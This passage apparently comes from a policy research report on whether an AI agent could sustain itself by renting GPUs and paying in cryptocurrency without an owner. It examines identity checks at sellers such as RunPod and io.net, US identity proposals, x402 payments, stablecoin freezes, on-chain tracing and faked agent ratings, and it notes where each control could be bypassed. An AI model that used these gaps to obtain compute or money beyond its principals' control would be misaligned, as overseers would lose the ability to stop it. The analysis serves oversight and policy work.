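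The protection no longer has to slow models down much. Asad and Grunseid ran models on a server with eight Blackwell B200s, with confidential mode on and off. With well-configured software, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1–3%. With standard software, the loss could be 30–40%, mostly because of avoidable delays in communication between the processor and the GPU. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they tested its speed but not its security.

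*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security review, found that Nvidia leaves many technical details undefined, and that its effort to keep existing software working has made the system more complex and created more places to attack.

Known physical attacks are a more immediate concern for an agent, because its host has physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reports that the 2025 attack that forged attestations can also defeat Nvidia's protection by allowing AI workloads to run without it. A remote agent could then receive a valid-looking attestation from an unprotected machine. Trusted execution environments are still useful against a curious administrator or a hacked operating system.

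### Whether checkpoints and spares are enough

The usual reply is that software can tolerate failures by saving checkpoints and moving elsewhere. For an agent's own work this is largely right. It doesn't need to save the weights of an open-weight model, and its notes, plans and recent text may take up only a few megabytes. If each save takes *C* seconds and failures come every *M* seconds on average, a standard approximation for the best interval between saves is

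$$\tau \approx \sqrt{2CM}$$

If each save takes one second and a failure occurs every 67 hours, the agent should save about every 12 minutes. It would then lose about 0.3% of its time to saving and repeated work.

But some actions can't be repeated safely. An agent that pays a supplier and crashes before recording the payment may pay again when it restarts. If a host loses its connection but keeps running, a replacement may start elsewhere, and both copies of the agent could then spend from the same wallet. Careful software can prevent both problems, but only if it keeps a shared record of payments on a machine that survives the failure.

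Restoring the model takes longer than restoring the notes. *SpotServe* (2023) describes a system that avoids a full restart by rearranging the model across the remaining machines and moving its working data. The system was built for Amazon's spot machines and tested on a record of availability from that cloud. Those machines usually give a warning before they shut down, but a marketplace host that loses power gives none.

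Renting a second server with eight H100s as a standby would avoid most of the wait but add $524 a day, doubling the GPU rent the agent has to cover. If the agent instead rents a replacement only after a failure, the $25 spent loading the new server adds less than 2% to the rent at one failure every 67 hours, although customers may leave during the outage.

An agent could also keep a smaller model ready on one A100, for about $40 a day, to handle simple requests until the large model is back online. An API-dependent agent can recover most easily, because it can cheaply keep a second small server running.

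## What identity checks and usage rules renters face

To rent its first server or replace a failed one, an agent needs a seller to accept it as a customer. On most GPU marketplaces, this requires an account that the company running the marketplace can later close.

| Seller | What a renter needs | Date of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Akash, used directly | A funded wallet, and a provider willing to bid | Documentation from 2026 |
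| Akash Console | Acceptance of the website's terms, and a card or a wallet | Documentation from 2026 |
| io.net | An account, opened with a login from a service such as Google or GitHub or with a confirmed e-mail address | Sign-up page undated, agent documentation from September 2026 |
| Vast.ai | An account, with Stripe processing any card payments | Company post undated, privacy policy from 18 June 2025 |
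| RunPod | An account, and a card or cryptocurrency, with an identity check before some cryptocurrency payments | Billing page from September 2026, terms dated 24 March 2026 |
| Hyperbolic | An account, and a card, bank transfer or cryptocurrency | Undated |

Render, Aethir and Nosana have rules of their own, so the table is not a guide to token networks in general.

RunPod is the most explicit of these sellers about identity checks. In its *Billing overview*, RunPod tells customers paying in cryptocurrency to complete "any required KYC verification" before their first payment, but it mentions no such step for cards. This difference runs against the usual assumption that paying in cryptocurrency means answering fewer questions, and probably exists because RunPod can rely on the bank's check of a cardholder. The phrase "any required" leaves it unclear which customers need verification.

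RunPod customers who want to pay by invoice must spend more than $5,000 and contact the sales team. New accounts can spend up to $80 an hour by default, and RunPod raises the limit as an account builds up a history. At the September prices of $1.99–2.89 per GPU-hour, $80 an hour pays for 27 to 40 H100s. The limit would stop a large training run, but not a self-hosting agent that needs eight H100s.

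### Promises in the terms

Much of the apparent screening in terms of service is a promise by the customer. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces RunPod's sanctions clause in *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*. Customers promise that they are not on a US or other applicable sanctions list, or owned by, controlled by or acting for anyone who is. They also promise that they are not in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or the Russian-held regions of Ukraine named in the clause, and are not part of the Venezuelan government. The clause doesn't require RunPod to check any of this.

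It also fits an ownerless agent badly, because the promises concern where a customer lives and who controls it, and software with no owner may have no true answer to either. The agent probably couldn't make a binding promise anyway, because no legal system treats an AI agent as a person able to sign a contract. If the agent's developer opened the account, the developer made the promises and would be answerable if they were false.

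RunPod also bars customers from opening a new account after it has suspended or terminated their old one "for any reason", according to ConductAtlas' *Ban on Re-Registration After Termination*. How well the ban works depends on whether RunPod's identity checks can recognise a returning customer.

A customer who thinks a suspension was a mistake has little recourse. According to a model-generated summary in ConductAtlas' *RunPod Terms of Service*, which no person has checked, disputes go to individual arbitration unless the customer opts out in writing within 30 days. The summary also lists a limit on RunPod's liability of $100 or the customer's last six months of payments, whichever is less. At RunPod's higher September price, $100 pays for a little over four hours on eight H100s.

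The date printed on a provider's terms may not reflect the latest change. ConductAtlas detected a change to RunPod's terms in October 2026, but the document was still dated 24 March. The change was only to the company's address.

### Forbidden work and closed accounts

Usage rules typically cover what the software does rather than whether a person is running it. Akash's AkashChat service, which sells model answers rather than GPU time, has fairly standard rules. Its *Terms of Service* forbids illegal activity, harassment, malicious code, spam, "automated abuse", impersonation and getting around rate limits, and Akash may suspend accounts that break the rules. These rules don't ban agents as such, but they could apply to an agent that floods the internet with low-quality blog posts, depending on what Akash counts as spam.

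GPU sellers have similar rules. TensorDock, another GPU marketplace, applies a single *Acceptable Use Policy* to both renters and hosts, covering user safety, intellectual property, privacy and authenticity. But a GPU seller usually sees less of the work than a model service, which receives every prompt. A GPU host that respects its customers' privacy sees only that the machine is busy, so it may learn of a violation only when somebody complains.

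Several parties can end a rental, and they differ in how much they need to know about the renter.

| Who can end it | How | Where this applies |
|---|---|---|
| The company running the marketplace | Closes the account | io.net, Vast.ai, RunPod, Hyperbolic |
| The machine's owner | Closes the lease or disconnects the machine | Any marketplace with independent hosts |
| The billing system | Stops the job when the money runs out | Akash, RunPod |
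| Whoever else controls the account | Stops the job or cancels the agent's access | Any account that a person opened for an agent |

RunPod's strictest rules concern billing. It stops every running job when a balance reaches zero, and deletes the data of any job without separate network storage. Customers can prevent this with automatic top-ups, but those charge a saved credit card, so an agent paying in cryptocurrency has to watch the balance itself. RunPod doesn't refund unused credits, so an agent that prepaid several months' rent and then lost its account could lose the money too.

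It is much harder to establish how often any of these companies closes an account, because terms of service list only what a company may do. To judge how strict a seller is in practice, a forecaster would need the number of closed accounts, the reasons and the share closed by mistake. The best-documented enforcement on these markets affected suppliers rather than renters. In 2024, io.net tightened its device checks and its count of connected GPUs collapsed.

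### Checks on suppliers

A marketplace has good reasons to know more about its hosts than about its renters, since it pays hosts and they can read their customers' data. RunPod once required every host on its Community Cloud to complete an identity check, according to an unofficial copy of a passage since deleted from its documentation. Larger hosts also had to sign a provider agreement and a service-level agreement, which sets standards for their service. The copy is weak evidence of RunPod's current practice, but the arrangement is plausible.

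Akash is stricter with people who rent out their home GPUs through Homenode than with its ordinary providers, who need nobody's approval. Under Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026) for Homenode, dated 18 February, suppliers contract with Overclock Labs.

A report that a marketplace "requires KYC" may therefore concern only the people who own the machines.

### io.net's Agent Cloud

io.net launched a service for agents on 25 March 2026. The company's press release, which appeared as The Green Sheet's *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), called it Agent Compute and promised that agents could obtain GPUs "without human intervention". BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026), a blog post by another company in the cryptocurrency business, went further. It claimed that agents could rent GPUs, pay in stablecoins and shut everything down "without a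 single ticket, KYC form, or login".

io.net's own documentation contradicts the last part. According to *Agent Cloud*, in a copy from September 2026, the user must first supply a personal API key from the io.net dashboard. An API key is a long password that identifies an account to a company's computers, and io.net rejects requests without a valid one. To get a key, somebody has to log in.

The service offers 18 tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. An agent with a key can use them to browse the available hardware, estimate a price, and start, extend or end a job, but none of them opens an account or issues a key.

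If the account has too little credit for a job, io.net replies with a bill. The agent can pay it in USDC, a stablecoin, and try again without anyone visiting the dashboard. The payment goes to the account the key belongs to, and any surplus stays there as credit. An agent could therefore pay for its own compute while the account remained in its developer's name.

Whoever holds the account keeps control of the agent's machines. The developer could cancel the agent's key, and anyone else with a suitable key to the same account could end the agent's jobs. Such an agent might pass Qu and colleagues' financial test for Level 2 without being any safer from its developer.

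The press release is also more modest than its headline. io.net's chief executive, Gaurav Sharma, presents the service as a way for startups and solo developers to avoid slow purchasing, and developers can set limits on spending and resources. According to the release, the marketplace has "over 10,000 GPUs", a small fraction of the 300,000 that io.net reportedly claimed earlier in the year.

io.net requires little proof of identity to open an account. Customers can log in through several other services or with an e-mail address confirmed by a one-time code, but neither method proves who they are. Paying by card would give io.net more information about a customer's identity. BlockEden.xyz may well be right that an agent can rent a GPU without a passport check, but its claim that the agent needs no login is wrong.

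By September, the documented service let an agent rent and pay on an existing account, an improvement over a website that a person has to click through. It still did not let software become a customer by itself, which a self-sustaining agent without a sponsor would need to do.

### Hyperbolic's AgentKit

Hyperbolic made a similar promise with AgentKit, a free software package for building agents that can use its marketplace. In a post introducing the package, the company describes an agent that lists the available GPUs, chooses the most cost-effective one, buys credits with a stablecoin, rents the machine and logs in. It says the whole process "happens without human intervention". In a second post, it describes agents gaining "the ability to control their own computer".

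The software is also designed to work through an account. A guide hosted by Mintlify shows that AgentKit's function for listing GPUs begins by fetching an API key. Hyperbolic's introduction to the code lists connecting a wallet to a Hyperbolic account as the first of the agent's computing functions, so the account must exist before the wallet can pay into it. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company whose agent software Hyperbolic adapted, offers a Hyperbolic module that also takes an API key and has functions for renting a machine, checking it and ending the rental.

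AgentKit's code is public, which makes Hyperbolic's claim easier to check. Anyone can see that the package automates choosing a machine and paying for it, but the code doesn't show who opened the account or whether any agent has rented a GPU this way outside a demonstration.

The hardware was also less ready than the promotion suggested. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Hyperbolic*, found that the Hyperbolic marketplace labelled its H100s and H200s "beta", and they listed security attestation among the critical problems it needed to fix. They confirm that the marketplace accepts cryptocurrency, bank transfers and cards.

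### The American proposal

The US government came close to requiring identity checks for much of this market. On 29 January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule for "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS) providers, which rent out computing hardware over the internet. The law firm briefing *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (Crowell & Moring, 2024) traces the proposal to two presidential orders, a January 2021 order on foreign hackers' use of American servers and the Biden administration's October 2023 order on AI.

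Under the proposal, American providers would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report certain cases in which those customers trained AI models. Foreign companies that resold American computing would also have had to identify their customers, so that someone would know who was using the machine even when the provider knew only the reseller. Stankey, Halm and colleagues, lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, warned that the proposal would impose significant duties to investigate customers, keep records and file reports.

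The government argued that foreign attackers rent American servers to harm the country's infrastructure and security, and might use them to train large AI models. It also noted that other industries already identify their customers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment.

The rule has not taken effect. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed and not enacted in May 2026 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, although the entry's summary is based on a copy of the text from March 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order in January 2025, but that did not revoke the 2021 order, which he had signed in his first term, so the identity checks still had a legal basis.

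If Commerce had adopted the rule, it would probably have covered most of the companies in the table. Stankey and colleagues describe IaaS as giving users remote access to servers and storage, which fits GPU rental well. RunPod, Vast.ai and Overclock Labs are American companies, and io.net's *Privacy Policy* (2023) lists the operator as io.net, inc., of New York. The small server that an API-dependent agent rents would also count as infrastructure. Buying a model's answers probably would not count, because the customer never gets a machine to run its own software on.

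The proposal covered foreign people and companies, and an agent without an owner has no nationality. A provider can only tell which customers are foreign by asking all of them, so in practice American customers would have had to answer some questions too. A provider that took the rule seriously would probably have turned away any customer that couldn't name a responsible person.

### Sanctions, export controls and European law

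Sanctions law already bars American companies from doing business with people on the US government's sanctions lists. A company can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the customer was, so a customer's false promise is only a partial defence. This gives companies a reason to collect more information than any identity-check law requires, although they can decide how much.

Export controls govern where advanced chips may go, but there has been dispute over whether they also restrict renting out those chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which was partly meant to stop China from using AI chips in data centres abroad, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). A second rule the next day introduced a "Know Your Customer" form, which applies to chip manufacturing and not to people who rent chips.

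The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* concluded that, once the rule was formally gone, no American export control would restrict providing computing through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* stressed that the government had issued three guidance documents on the same day, which added to what companies must investigate. So no general licence requirement for renting out GPUs remained, but a seller that ignored signs of a forbidden military customer would still take a legal risk.

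European law tends to require checks on suppliers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online marketplaces to collect identity details from traders who sell to consumers through them, with exemptions for small companies. It could apply to a large GPU marketplace whose hosts sell to consumers, but it doesn't require the marketplace to identify the buyer. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates those who develop or use AI systems, and doesn't require a company that only rents out GPUs to identify its customers.

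### A market without an operator

Rules like these need somebody to obey them, and Akash's protocol has no customer department that a regulator could instruct.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a US federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning parts of Tornado Cash, a service for mixing cryptocurrency. Those parts were blockchain programs that nobody could change or control, and the court held that they were not property that the Treasury could block. Software without an owner can therefore fall outside a law written for people and their property.

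The comparison with Akash is limited, though. Holders of the AKT token vote on changes to the network and have voted on how to spend its community fund. More importantly, a GPU is a physical object that somebody owns. An American who rents out servers through Akash would look much like an IaaS provider under the proposed rule, regardless of how the customer found them. Akash had 61 providers in June 2026, few enough for an authority to contact each one.

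The company behind the Akash Console is another obvious target, and so is Overclock Labs, which brought in many of the network's best GPUs. An American identity rule that covered these companies and the American providers would not reach foreign owners who bid on orders directly, unless they were reselling American computing. A regulator could probably remove much of the hardware that makes the protocol useful for running large models this way, but couldn't close the protocol itself.

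### The dispute over identity checks

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue for such checks. They say a government can control rented computing more precisely than chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer gets and suspend access at any time, while a chip is much harder to take back once it has left the country.

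The proposal was aimed at developers of the most advanced models, with a threshold meant to be high enough to spare everyone else. A self-hosting agent would fall far below it. The 2023 presidential order, for example, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training a model, and eight H100s running at full speed would take about 400 years to reach it. Commerce's proposed customer-identification rules would have mattered more for agents, because they didn't depend on training a large model.

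Identity checks on accounts that agents use are useful mainly because they make somebody answerable. A person can still open an account and leave an agent to run on it, but the check gives investigators a name if the agent causes harm. Hyperdimensional objects to anonymous accounts with access to large-scale computing for a similar reason.

Privacy is the most serious objection to checking everyone. Renters include researchers, journalists and people living under hostile governments, and a small marketplace that collected their passports would attract thieves. Banks also hold such documents, but they have regulators and large security budgets. A seller could reduce the risk by having a specialist confirm a customer's identity without passing on the documents, although the specialist would then hold a large number of them.

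Identity checks cost the most, relative to spending, for small customers. RunPod lets people start with $10, so each dollar spent checking such a customer is a tenth of the first deposit. Eight H100s on Akash cost about $15,700 a month, and a dollar is less than 0.01% of that. This favours checking only customers who spend above some threshold, but the threshold is hard to choose. An agent running a small model on an RTX 4090 spends about $9 a day, as a student might. A threshold of $500 a day would exempt that agent and cover one running Mistral Large 4 on eight H100s, but it would also cover many ordinary startups.

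Opponents also argue that checks would drive customers to sellers abroad or to networks without an operator. This is probably right for small servers, because so many companies rent them out. It is less convincing for large GPUs, since Akash, for example, has too few of them to absorb many customers from larger marketplaces. Displacement would be a bigger problem if networks like Akash gained more data-centre GPUs, or if large sellers in other countries declined to adopt similar rules.

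The checks may also be ineffective. In AISI tests, the best models usually passed simplified identity checks, so a confirmed email address is weak evidence that a customer is human. Tying the account to a legally responsible person would be more effective, but it would cost more and require collecting more private information. The argument for such a check is strongest when a customer wants many powerful GPUs and weakest when they want one gaming card for an afternoon.

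## How an agent could pay, and who can stop the payment

An agent that finds a willing seller can easily create a wallet to pay from, and several GPU sellers take cryptocurrency. But the agent has to get money into the wallet, and the companies that issue the most convenient coins can freeze them. The blockchain also publicly records every transfer.

### Why a wallet is easier to get than a bank account

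In conventional finance, a new customer must open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and agree on who is liable if something goes wrong. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, gives these requirements as reasons why a software agent can't simply appear as a party to a transaction. A blockchain has none of these requirements and accepts a transfer if the signature matches the wallet's key, whether a person or a program signed it.

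A shell company or trust set up for an agent still depends on human directors or beneficiaries, as *The Agent Economy* acknowledges. Card companies have started to serve agents, but on behalf of cardholders, so their services suit an agent that has a sponsor. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, gives an agent substitute card credentials with spending limits, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026).

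An agent with its own wallet may still depend on several companies.

| Who can intervene | What they can do | When the agent depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Suspend an account or block withdrawals | When it changes dollars into cryptocurrency or back |
| Card processor | Refuse or close a merchant account | When its customers pay by card |
| Facilitator, which checks and submits payments | Decline a payment | When the seller uses one |
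| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze an address, and in some cases destroy the balance | Whenever it holds that issuer's coin |

An agent that earned stablecoins and spent them directly could operate without an exchange or a card processor, but it would need customers who pay in cryptocurrency, which rules out most of the public. Exchanges also matter to a GPU owner who pays for electricity in dollars, because the owner has to sell the coins somewhere and has good reason to refuse any that an exchange might reject.

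### An x402 payment, step by step

The best-known system for payments by software is x402, which lets a program pay as part of an ordinary web request. Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed it, and it launched in May 2025, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. The name comes from the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers set aside in 1997 but hardly anyone used.

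Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes the process, which runs as follows when the seller uses a facilitator.

1. The agent requests something that costs money, such as a model's answer.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402 and its terms, including the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorization that names the payer, the recipient, the amount, a period of validity and a number that works only once. No money moves yet.
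4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorization attached.
5. The facilitator checks that the authorization is valid and meets the seller's terms.
6. The server does the work.
7. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain, pays the transaction fee and waits for confirmation.
8. The server delivers the result with a receipt.

The one-time number prevents anyone from cashing the same authorization twice, but a restarted agent can still pay twice by signing a new one. The agent also pays before it sees the result, and no card company can reverse the charge if the result is useless. Zhang and colleagues list this weak link between payment and service among the main unsolved problems of such systems. The risk is small for an answer that costs a tenth of a cent, but much larger for a week's GPU rent paid in advance.

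Paying separately for every request would be a clumsy way to rent a machine for days. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, also offers sessions, in which the buyer puts money in escrow and signs vouchers as it uses the service. *SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, calls MPP the most operationally mature of the protocols it reviewed. However, Visa reports that MPP handled only about $25,000 in the weeks after its launch in March 2026.

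Conway, a service for agents meant to pay their own bills, takes payment through x402.

### Who runs the facilitators

A facilitator can refuse to process a payment but can't take the agent's money. According to Cloudflare, the facilitator never holds the funds and only checks and submits a transfer that the buyer has already signed. Coinbase runs the public facilitator that Cloudflare uses in its examples, as well as a commercial service that has handled over 100 million transactions worth $28 million. Coinbase says the commercial service declines payments that involve addresses on US sanctions lists or that its software flags as high-risk. The service charges sellers a tenth of a cent per transaction after the first 1,000 each month.

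*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 facilitators on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments. One facilitator handled 64% of the payments on Base, and one handled 68% on Solana, another blockchain. Coinbase is probably the largest facilitator on Base, because its 100 million transactions would be more than half of all those the study found on the two chains.

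This gives Coinbase a good deal of influence, but sellers can avoid its screening. They can check and submit payments themselves, or run the open-source software described in Fireblocks' *x402 facilitator overview*. Other facilitators were already operating on the Polygon blockchain when Coinbase arrived there. The seller makes this choice, so an agent that Coinbase blocks has to find a seller that doesn't use Coinbase.

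Screening also checks the wallet's address, not who controls it, so an agent whose wallet has no connection to crime or sanctions should pass without giving a name. The check could stop a known thief from buying compute, but it was not designed to detect software without an owner.

### How much of the traffic is real commerce

x402 has handled a very large number of transactions, but they are poor evidence of demand. The facilitator pays the transaction fee, so a seller can pay itself millions of times at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments they found on Base came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each.

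Their data covers 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Automation and regular timing don't help identify fake payments, because real agents are automated too. They therefore checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it.

| Kind of payment on Base | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money circles within a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
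| Internal: payer and recipient belong to one linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the money reaches someone outside any known group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In one group, a funder put in $10,000 and sent money to 337 wallets in amounts of $40 or $50. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of what it received back to the funder. Ling and colleagues count this group as internal rather than fictitious because a little money left the group. Some internal payments might come from real customers of a company that manages wallets for many agents.

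Genuine commerce was worth an estimated $188,000 to $20.3 million, out of a total of $44.1 million. The lower figure counts only unattributed payments to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue, so it misses private services. The upper figure includes everything not shown to be fictitious. The range is too wide to show whether the market is growing, but even the upper figure is less than half the total.

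Using a different filter, Visa and the data firm Artemis put genuine x402 volume at $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026. A later update raised this to $19 million, and about 4,000 wallets made 90% of the spending, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. Artemis keeps its detection method secret so that cheats can't adapt to it, but this also means outsiders can't check the result. It classed an average of 64% of transactions as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*. Daily transactions fell from about 731,000 in December to 57,000 in February, according to BeInCrypto.

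None of these estimates separates agents from ordinary scripts. Hodge (2026) tried to separate them in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs. He started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like spending by agents.

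The range depends on what counts as agent behaviour. Hodge assumed that an agent pays varying amounts, while a script pays the same amount each time. His strict test also required months of activity and either more than one seller or an entry in a public agent registry. An agent that paid one model service a fixed price for every answer would fail both tests, so he may have missed some agents.

Hodge estimates that the agents he identified spent a total of $5,000–11,000 a month through x402 in 2026, apparently based on his strict test. That is less than the $15,700 a month that one self-hosting agent would need for a server with eight H100s on Akash. His looser test implies about $120,000 a month, enough for seven or eight such servers. Agents can also pay in ways that x402 data doesn't show, including ordinary transfers and their developers' cards.

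Sellers also seem to do little business. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base in Coinbase's catalogue, but only 811 distinct recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96. An agent hoping to earn its rent by selling services to other agents would have found very few customers here.

### Freezing the money

A stablecoin's issuer controls the program that records who owns the coins. For the two largest stablecoins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, that program includes a blacklist. A blacklisted address still shows its balance, but the holder of its key can't send the coins. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026), a white paper aimed at businesses, warns that keeping one's own keys gives no protection against this.

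The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of 2025, requires issuers to be technically able to obey a lawful order to seize, freeze or destroy their coins or to block a transfer, according to *GENIUS Act Summary* (2025). Under the definition in US Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27*, the order can come from a court or from a federal agency acting within its legal powers. Issuers also count as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The GENIUS Act takes effect by January 2027, but both issuers were freezing coins long before Congress passed it.

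An exemption for private transfers in federal stablecoin legislation would probably not help an agent. Mondaq's *Federal stablecoin legislation poised to implement comprehensive regulatory framework*, written while the law was still a bill, describes an exemption for direct transfers between two individuals acting for themselves without an intermediary. Software is not an individual, and the exemption applies to the law's restrictions on issuing and selling stablecoins, not to the power to freeze them.

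Tether freezes far more than Circle. It blacklisted 7,268 addresses holding $3.29 billion on two blockchains between 2023 and 2025, according to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*. The total it had frozen reached $4.4 billion by April 2026, when it worked with US authorities to freeze $344 million at two addresses, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026). Earlier that year, ForkLog put the supply of Tether's USDT at about $184 billion and Circle's USDC at $75 billion.

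The gap between the issuers comes mostly from their policies. According to AMLBot, Tether works with police and blockchain analysts and freezes coins on its own initiative, while Circle freezes them only in response to court orders and sanctions. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money moving through x402 was in USDC, so an agent that uses x402 mostly holds USDC, whose issuer, Circle, is slower to freeze coins.

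A freeze is hard to reverse. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that only 3.6% of the addresses Tether blacklisted came off the list, and that Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT frozen in 2025. A person can hire a lawyer and prove where the money came from, but an agent without an owner would struggle to do either.

Freezes do not usually target small agents. EMM Legal counts 4,858 addresses frozen in 12 months, holding $2.24 billion in total, or about $460,000 each on average. An agent with a month's rent in reserve would have a small fraction of that, and would probably attract attention only if somebody connected it to a crime.

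A freeze also doesn't directly shut down any machines. An agent on Akash pays from credit it has already deposited, so its machine would keep running until the credit ran out. A $5,000 deposit would keep eight H100s running for more than nine days. The authorities could act faster by going to the machine's owner, if they knew which machine it was.

### What the public ledger shows

The blockchain can help show who is behind a wallet. A new wallet is empty, and the first transfer into it permanently links it to whoever sent the money. Ling and colleagues used such links to group wallets that looked independent. On Base, it took 112 wallets to account for half of all payments, but only three operators after they grouped the wallets by who controlled or funded them.

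The trail stops at exchanges because they pay thousands of unrelated customers from the same addresses. But an exchange that verifies its customers knows which of them made a withdrawal. The three wallets behind most of the self-payments received their first money from the exchanges Binance and Gate, so an investigator with a court order could ask those exchanges who withdrew it.

If an agent had earned all its own money, tracing its incoming payments would lead investigators to its customers rather than to an owner. Its outgoing payments would be more useful, because they would lead to the seller that rents it a machine, and the seller's records might show which machine.

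Finding the right transfers among millions of tiny ones may be harder. Hodge points out that alarms built for human customers work badly for agents, whose payments are below nearly every value threshold but frequent enough to exceed nearly every frequency threshold. Large payments for GPU rental would be easier to notice than purchases of single answers from a model.

Privacy coins avoid both freezing and most tracing. Monero, the best known, hides the sender, recipient and amount, and has no issuer that could freeze it. But these coins are a poor way to buy compute. Nearly every merchant in the x402 catalogue asks for USDC, according to Hodge, and Coinbase's facilitator doesn't support Monero's blockchain. Privacy coins also fluctuate in price, unlike stablecoins, and are harder to exchange in large amounts because several big exchanges have stopped trading them.

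### A registry of agents

If sellers can't identify an agent's owner, they might judge the agent by its record. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, provides public registries for this purpose. One holds agents' identities, each with a link to a file describing the agent's services, and another holds customers' ratings. A third, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet in use when Xiong, Li and colleagues studied the system in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

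The data cover every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in late January to 13 May 2026. A registration with no link to a file counts as never activated.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Never activated | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings flagged as coordinated | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
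| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 identities (7%) had a valid file that listed a service. Some of the others may be names reserved for later use, but agents that stayed inactive for more than a day after registration seldom became active.

Xiong and colleagues flagged ratings as coordinated when the reviewers' wallets traced back to the same original funder. A shared funder is strong evidence of coordination but not proof, because, as Ling and colleagues point out, one company may fund wallets for many unrelated customers. But other evidence supports the general conclusion. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no proof of payment or link to a task, and only 6% of reviewers on Base had ever made a payment of the kind x402 uses.

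The ratings are also very easy to manipulate. The registry's standard summary is a plain average, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, anyone can move the average to a target τ with a single rating of

$$v = (n+1)\,\tau - n\,m$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one more perfect score to reach an average of 90. Adding that score costs about a quarter of a cent on Base.

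Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, grouping reviewers by funder, and requiring proof of payment with each rating. Proof of payment would be useful only if the registry could also tell that the customer was independent, because an x402 payment is about as cheap to fake as a rating. An agent's operator could pay the agent from a second wallet, get the money back, and attach the genuine receipt to a rating.

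### "Know Your Agent" and the case against it

Others want to identify the person or company behind an agent. "Know Your Agent" proposals adapt the identity check to software, so that the seller learns which agent it is dealing with, who authorized it and what it may spend. According to Zhang and colleagues, the payment company Skyfire already offers a version that links agents' identities and credentials to a directory of services.

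Gong supports the idea by arguing that an agent always acts for a person or institution, which remains legally responsible, and that records should be enough to reconstruct what the agent did and who allowed it. He believes agents will be most useful if they act within clear limits, because banks and other firms can then safely delegate more to them. Visa raises the related question of whether the user, the company running the agent, the model's developer or the merchant should answer for a bad purchase. Existing law gives no clear answer.

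This approach assumes that somebody is behind the agent. *The Agent Economy* rejects that assumption and argues that agents will remain mere tools as long as they depend on human intermediaries. It proposes replacing courts with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold a payment and release it when conditions are met. An agent could also pledge its reputation as security for a debt, since it would lose future business if it defaulted.

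Both substitutes are weak for renting GPUs. A smart contract such as Akash's escrow pays the provider even if the machine doesn't work properly. Reputation provides no security if anyone can fake it for a fraction of a cent. Circle can also blacklist a smart contract that holds USDC.

Selling to a wallet without an identity check makes much more sense for small purchases. A seller that charges a tenth of a cent and collects the money before delivering takes almost no financial risk, and any identity check would cost more than the sale brings in. An API-dependent agent could buy many of its answers this way. Skipping the check makes much less sense when renting out a server with eight H100s, because the check costs little compared with the rent.

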